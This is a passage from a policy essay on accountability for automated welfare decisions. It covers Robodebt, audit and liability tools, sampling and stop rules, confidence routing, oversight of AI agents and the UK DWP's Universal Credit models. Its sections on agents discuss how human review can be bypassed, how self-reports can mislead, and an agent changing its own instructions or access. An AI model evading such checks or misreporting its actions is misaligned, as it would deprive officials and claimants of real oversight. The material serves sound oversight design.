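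The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both have retired, and neither will face prosecution, because the investigation found too little evidence admissible in a criminal court. Witnesses had to answer the commission's questions, which helped to establish what happened but also means that prosecutors can't use key admissions against them.

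The other four, including Morrison and the former head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission held that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for new legislation had disappeared, but the anti-corruption body thought a minister with 51 proposals in one budget submission was entitled to rely on the department's assurances. If that is right, a minister can answer to Parliament for a scheme without being personally at fault. The Royal Commission likewise left it to Parliament and voters to judge the responsibility of another minister, Marise Payne. But Parliament and voters may not see what ministers read, because the government rejected the Commission's call to end the special exemption for cabinet documents under freedom-of-information law.

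If the reasons that count are those in the legislation, Robodebt failed the tracking condition, because its output did not depend on what people had earned in each fortnight. It tracked the government's wish for savings much better. The tracing result is more surprising, because the difficulty lay in making people who understood the scheme answer for it. The formula was transparent and fit on one line, and Withnell understood that averaging was central to the scheme. Recipients were the first crumple zone, since DHS presumed that they were at fault and charged them a fee for it. Frontline staff were the next, and some took calls from people who were attempting suicide.

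### Tools that make answering possible

Each tool below supplies a part of accountability that may be missing. Robodebt is a useful test of these tools because its documents are now public.

| Tool | What it adds | Would it have helped against Robodebt? |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Someone who has to find out | Probably, if one person had answered for both departments' work |
| Decision log | A way to reconstruct a case | Mostly afterwards, by showing which debts relied on averaging |
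| Public register | Outsiders can read the rule | It might have brought the criticism of late 2016 forward by a year |
| Contract terms | Access to a supplier's system | Hardly, because the fault lay in the government's own rule |
| Independent audit | A check by someone with no stake | Only with the power to search files |
| Liability | Money for victims and a cost for the agency | Yes, but after years of harm |

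A named owner should sign a statement of what the system does, which law permits it and who checked. A signature alone gives little assurance. In 2017 the head of Australia's Department of Social Services signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that Robodebt met legal requirements, and the Royal Commission found that he had not asked whether this was true. The owner should therefore attach the legal advice, including any that contradicts the statement.

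A decision log extends the kind of audit trail Citron wanted to cover what the official saw and did. It lets the city show whether Marta's caseworker ever had her pay dates. Logs also need a deletion date. DHS kept tax data that its own protocol required it to destroy, and used some of it to pursue people years later.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public register. Each entry describes an algorithmic tool, its owner and supplier, its data, its risks and how staff use its output. In February 2024 the government made entries compulsory for central departments, by policy rather than statute. The Guardian reported that November that no department had added an entry since the requirement began. More followed, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 entries in January 2025. A reader can't tell from a short register whether departments use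 few tools or fail to report them. A city could check its own register against its software invoices and refuse to pay for any system without an entry.

The city has to settle the contract terms before it buys a system, because the supplier has little reason to open the system once the city depends on it. The city should own the logs and have the right to inspect code and test results, in confidence if necessary. The supplier should report defects and changes, and give evidence if a tenant sues. Amsterdam wrote standard clauses of this kind for its algorithm purchases. They might have prevented Houston's problem, although a large supplier may refuse to accept them from a small town.

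An auditor who sees only what the agency chooses to send can endorse an unlawful scheme, as the Ombudsman did in 2017. The Royal Commission therefore recommended giving officials a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information. The government says it has carried out both recommendations. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of automated decision-making* outlines an audit of how Services Australia manages automated decisions, but contains no findings.

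Liability gives victims compensation, which the other tools can't. But an agency pays it from public funds, so taxpayers bear the cost and the people who made the decision may not notice it. Suppliers often pay little. The EU's revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. A tenant who has lost only her supplement would have to rely on other law.

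### Whether personal liability makes officials defer

Some people object that officials who risk punishment for their decisions will protect themselves by following the AI system. An official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone, whereas one who confirms a wrong output can blame the system.

The objection depends on how the penalty for overriding a correct output compares with the penalty for confirming a wrong one. A self-interested official weighs these penalties the way the benefits office weighed a wrongful flag against a missed fraud.

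If an official's penalty for a mistaken override is four times the penalty for a mistaken confirmation, she overrides only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that the system is wrong. Doubling both penalties doesn't change this threshold, but making them equal lowers it to 50 per cent.

Field evidence suggests that officials make whichever choice would be easier to defend if it proved wrong, whether or not the software recommended it. Clerks in Poland's job centres feared their supervisors and almost never changed the profiles that software assigned to jobseekers. Judges in Virginia often rejected software's advice to release people, fearing the headlines if someone they released committed a crime.

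Heavy penalties can do harm even when they are equal, because frightened officials may hide mistakes. The Royal Commission described a culture in both Australian departments that discouraged people from passing on bad news. Harsher punishment for honest error would probably have made that culture worse. Personal penalties fit conduct that an official controls, such as lying, ignoring evidence or acting on prejudice. Both findings of corruption over Robodebt concerned deliberate deception. The city should pay for honest mistakes that officials make under its rules and workload.

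Staff who report a problem need protection too. In *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, Neilson (2026) reports a staff member's allegation that she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission. If the allegation is true, the agency punished someone for helping to hold it to account.

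## Testing the safeguards while the system is running

Public bodies often learn of their failures by accident, as Australia did with its unlawful payment cancellations. To find its mistakes sooner, a city has to look for them on a schedule and decide beforehand what it will do if it finds too many. For the housing supplement, the schedule could look like this:

1. Each month the city draws a random sample of finished files, approvals as well as refusals. Two officials decide each file afresh without seeing the system's output or each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement.
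2. The city places files with known mistakes among the reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch.
3. It compares override rates, and the share of appeals that succeed, between offices and between groups of tenants.
4. If wrong refusals in the sample reach a number that the council has fixed in advance, the system stops sending refusals.

### What each measure can hide

The fresh decisions are the most useful of these measures, because they don't depend on anyone complaining. They can still miss a mistake that the officials share with the software, such as the misreading of the law at Services Australia. The officials in Marta's city should therefore work from the by-law and the original payslips, not from the manual that the programmers used. A third official has to settle disagreements, because the officials also make mistakes of their own. If they wrongly disagree with 3 per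 cent of correct outputs, a system that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases will appear to be wrong in about 4 per cent.

Airports test baggage screeners with software that sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to an X-ray image. A benefits office can test its reviewers in a similar way by planting files that contain mistakes, but these have to be closed or fictitious files so that no real tenant loses money. The test shows only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Nobody would have planted a file like Marta's before anyone knew about four-weekly pay. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files or become more suspicious of everything, so the city should plant some correct files too and count how many of those the reviewers wrongly change. Small tests are imprecise. A team that catches 20 of 50 planted mistakes could have a true catch rate anywhere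 from about 26 to 54 per cent.

A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is reading the files. The planted files help to tell these apart. If reviewers rarely override the system but catch most planted mistakes, the system is probably accurate. An overall override rate of 4 per cent might also hide two opposite problems, with one office never overriding anything and another overriding far too much. Few successful appeals may likewise mean that decisions are sound or that tenants have given up.

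Sampling is feasible on a national scale. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) samples benefit claims to estimate how much it pays wrongly. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the sampling covered 91 per cent of benefit spending in 2025–26. DWP estimated that overpayments made up 8.5 per cent of its spending on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age.

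Such figures depend on what the agency counts as an error. DWP reports underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes, an estimated £3.7 billion, separately from its fraud and error statistics. The National Audit Office has also objected since 2018–19 that DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring other benefits that its own records show. A city should write down its definition of an error before it draws the first sample, or it may be tempted to reclassify awkward cases afterwards.

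### How many files to check

Suppose the city wants to know whether a system makes any mistakes at all. If a share *e* of its outputs is wrong, the chance that one random file is right is 1 − *e*, and the chance that *n* files are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, the city needs

(1 − *e*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (1 − *e*).

If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, *n* is 299. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the error rate, which gives 300. If all 299 files are right, the system may still make mistakes, but its error rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in twenty.

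Estimating the error rate takes many more files. For a margin of error *d* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the city needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *e* × (1 − *e*) / *d*².

The term *e* × (1 − *e*) measures how much files vary, and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate will contain the true error rate in about 95 per cent of samples. If the city expects an error rate of about 5 per cent and wants an estimate within one percentage point of the true rate, it needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 files. If two officials each review every file, at 12 minutes a file, each would spend 365 hours. Halving the margin to half a point would take about 7,300 files.

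The required sample size depends little on the size of the programme. A city with 10,000 files could manage with about 1,544, while a country with ten million needs the full 1,825. But the city needs a sample of that size for each group whose error rate it wants to know this precisely. If few tenants have four-weekly pay, it should sample them more heavily and correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall rate.

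Both formulas assume that the files were selected at random. Appealed cases are not a random sample, because tenants choose whether to appeal. As with the aged-care reviews, the success rate of appeals doesn't reveal the overall error rate, and collecting ten times as many appeals would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. Files that officials investigated because they looked suspicious aren't a random sample either.

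### Choosing the number that stops the system

Suppose the council accepts that up to 5 per cent of refusals may be wrong, and officials check 400 random refusals a month. If the error rate is exactly 5 per cent, they should find 20 mistakes a month on average. A rule that stopped the system at 20 mistakes would therefore stop it in about half of all months by chance alone. A rule that stopped it at 28 would do so in about one month in twenty at an error rate of 5 per cent, and in about four months in five at 8 per cent.

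Even under the second rule, a system at the limit has a nearly 50% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. The first alarm should therefore pause refusals while officials check another 400 files. If that second sample is bad too, the council can stop using the system. During the pause, the city will pay some tenants who don't qualify, but this council has already said it prefers that to wrongly refusing tenants who do.

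Current rules leave the organisations involved to set their own thresholds. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 British and EU policy documents on checking AI in public services. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and requires the bodies using those systems to suspend them under certain risk conditions, but it doesn't set a common threshold. In an example from a British testing framework, reviewers must find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be enough for summaries of consultation responses, but if the same threshold were applied to refusals, almost 200 in every 1,000 could be unacceptable.

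A stop rule also requires people who can do the work once the system is off. If the caseworkers who could read a payslip have left, the city will be under great pressure to ignore the rule.

### Letting the system choose what people see

Many offices would like to save reviewers' time by routing, in which the system finalises outputs when its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person for review. This works only if confidence is lower for wrong outputs. A model could wrongly treat Marta's €2,000 as ordinary monthly income with very high confidence, and then no caseworker would see her file.

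Yorke tested how much routing depends on technical details by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight versions of the setup, using the same model with different instructions or output formats. Each version matched human coders' labels on between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the questions, yet 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the version.

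Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a reviewer. Depending on the version, the rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs. The last row of this table follows from Yorke's figures:

| | Default instructions | Instructions to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent to a reviewer | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Agreement with human coders, all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
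| Agreement with human coders, outputs not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of all disagreements that no reviewer would see | about 35% | about 98% |

Routing helped somewhat with the default instructions, although about a third of the apparent mistakes would still have passed unseen. It was almost useless when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. An office that kept the same model and threshold but changed the instructions could therefore lose nearly all of its human review without noticing.

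The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Yorke studied one task and one old model, and observed no reviewers. In the step-by-step version, the procedure may have read the score before the model gave its final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer. Topic labels are also matters of judgement, so some disagreements may be the human coders' mistakes. A newer model with a properly tested confidence score might do much better, but an office can find that out only by testing its own setup, and it has to test again after each change.

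The test also shows how a supplier could make a system look better than it is. When Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the default version's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, though no labels had changed. The city should ask suppliers which cases they left out of their accuracy figures.

For the supplement, the city could keep routing cases by the system's confidence but send every refusal to a person, however high that confidence is. It should also check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. If 299 sampled outputs contain no mistakes, errors among high-confidence outputs are probably rare.

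### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, such as searching a register, writing to an employer and drafting a decision. If an agent handles 1,200 claims a day and takes 40 steps on each, it takes 48,000 steps a day, too many for anyone to check. Even if each step is right 99 per cent of the time, only 67 per cent of claims (0.99⁴⁰) go through without a mistake, assuming that mistakes are independent and stay uncorrected. Agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so the true figure may be much higher, and the city has to test complete claims to find it.

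It can decide which steps need approval by asking what each one does to people and how easily the city can undo it.

| A person approves first | Officials check a sample afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sending a refusal or stopping a payment | Reading and sorting documents |
| Writing to a tenant's employer or landlord | Searching the payroll register |
| Changing a record that other agencies use | Calculating income |
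| Changing the agent's own instructions or access | Drafting a letter that nobody has sent |

The agent's access rights should enforce the left-hand column, because an account that can't send refusals is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to send them. The approving official needs the original documents as well as the case file the agent assembled. For the later checks, the city should use logs from the register and the payment system rather than rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

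Approving steps one at a time misses harm that builds up across many of them. Moving one file down the queue is easy to reverse and hardly seems worth an official's time. But if an agent does this to every tenant the city has underpaid, it recreates the queue that the supplier once tuned to recover money. So officials also have to look at overall results, such as how long different groups wait.

A second AI system could check every step, which no human team can do. It would probably catch many mistakes, but it may make some of the same ones as the first system. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight versions gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. All eight used the same model, so a checker from a different developer might be more independent. The city could test this by planting mistakes for the checker to find, as it does for its human reviewers.

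There is still little research on agents in public bodies. In 2025 Chris Schmitz, Jonathan Rystrøm and Jan Batzner interviewed civil servants about overseeing agents and found that public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals. Agents, however, need continuous supervision by people who know the daily work. Rystrøm, Schmitz and others also examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare systems. They looked for tests that were realistic and specific to the public sector, assessed how an agent reaches a result, and reported measures public bodies care about. No benchmark met all these criteria, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that an agent will handle benefit claims lawfully.

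Evidence about other kinds of AI may not apply to agents either. Rystrøm and colleagues treat agents as a separate class of AI, and found that 41 per cent of the papers they reviewed on AI in public administration drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

### Britain's test on Universal Credit claims

In November 2026, DWP was running a limited live test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reports that the department says AI only helps to choose the cases and staff make all decisions.

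The checks are called Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim "at risk of being incorrect" may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. DWP says the programme has stopped over £1 billion in incorrect payments. The programme had covered more than a million cases when DWP announced that figure. DWP also argues that reviews protect claimants, because overpayments can leave them in debt.

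That is a real benefit, but a review can do harm even if it finds nothing. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whom DWP reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. The department is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but one of hers ended on 20 May 2026 and the next began on 12 November, less than six months later. DWP apologised and told her she will face no more reviews. Nothing in the article connects her case to the new model, but her experience shows why a test should count repeat reviews and complaints as well as money saved.

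DWP's answers to Parliament reveal little about how it selects people. In January 2026 a minister said the department does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation."

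The reply can be true even if a model selects claims for review, because a review may uncover suspected fraud but is not itself a fraud investigation. But anyone who relied on the reply would not have learned that a model might be used to select which claims officials review. Earlier, DWP released data protection assessments for the review programme with large parts blacked out. In one part, only the words "There will always be a human intervention" were left visible, according to a thread of that title on the welfare-rights forum rightsnet.

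DWP has published more about an older machine-learning model, which flags requests for Universal Credit advances, early payments that new claimants can ask for. DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances machine learning* model covers the year to March 2025 and includes statistics on protected groups. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants that year, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, part of the same assessment. The analysis showed that the model disproportionately referred older claimants and non-UK nationals, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal analyses of pilot tools, and its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported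 illness.

Publication helped at least one outside body. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, drew on the fairness assessment, the model's entry in the public register and reports by other regulators when it examined the advances model in August. However, a watchdog that reads DWP's analysis can check the reasoning but not the underlying cases. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that Neil Couling, DWP's director general for fraud, once promised MPs that analysts from outside the teams running the system would oversee such work. That is better than letting a team check its own work, but the analysts still work for the department.

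At the same hearing, DWP's permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, said that publishing too much could help fraudsters. This is a fair reason to keep the model's exact inputs and weights from the public, though not from an auditor. It's hard to see how publishing error rates by group, or the threshold at which DWP would stop using the model, could help anyone cheat. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, as saying that government is "doomed to fail in this area" without public trust.

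To judge the new model, an outsider would need results for three sets of claims: those the model selected, those the existing method selected, and a random set. For each set, DWP would report how many claims were overpaid, underpaid or correct, how long the reviews lasted, and how often it stopped payments during them. Government Transformation repeats a report that the advances model is three times as effective as manual sampling, but a relative figure isn't enough, because it could mean that 6 per cent of the model's flags are right instead of 2 per cent, or 60 per cent instead of 20.

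The test also has to be large enough, or it may find no significant bias against a small group even when there is some. DWP once expected about 30 per cent of reviewed claims to be incorrect, according to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. Suppose the true figure is 35 per cent for most claimants but 30 per cent for disabled ones, so that the model sends disabled people through more needless reviews. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, DWP would need about 1,375 reviews from each group. If it selected claimants without regard to group, it would need about 27,500 reviews to include that many people from a group that made up 5 per cent of claimants.

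DWP could test the new model without reviewing any more people, because it already checks a sample of Universal Credit claims each year to estimate fraud and error. It could run the model on those claims, with no consequences for the claimants, and compare the scores with what officials found. This would show how often the model would wrongly flag people in each group and how many incorrect claims it misses. Reviewing only the claims the model selects cannot reveal the ones it misses. An independent auditor could repeat the calculation from the same records without publishing anything useful to a fraudster.
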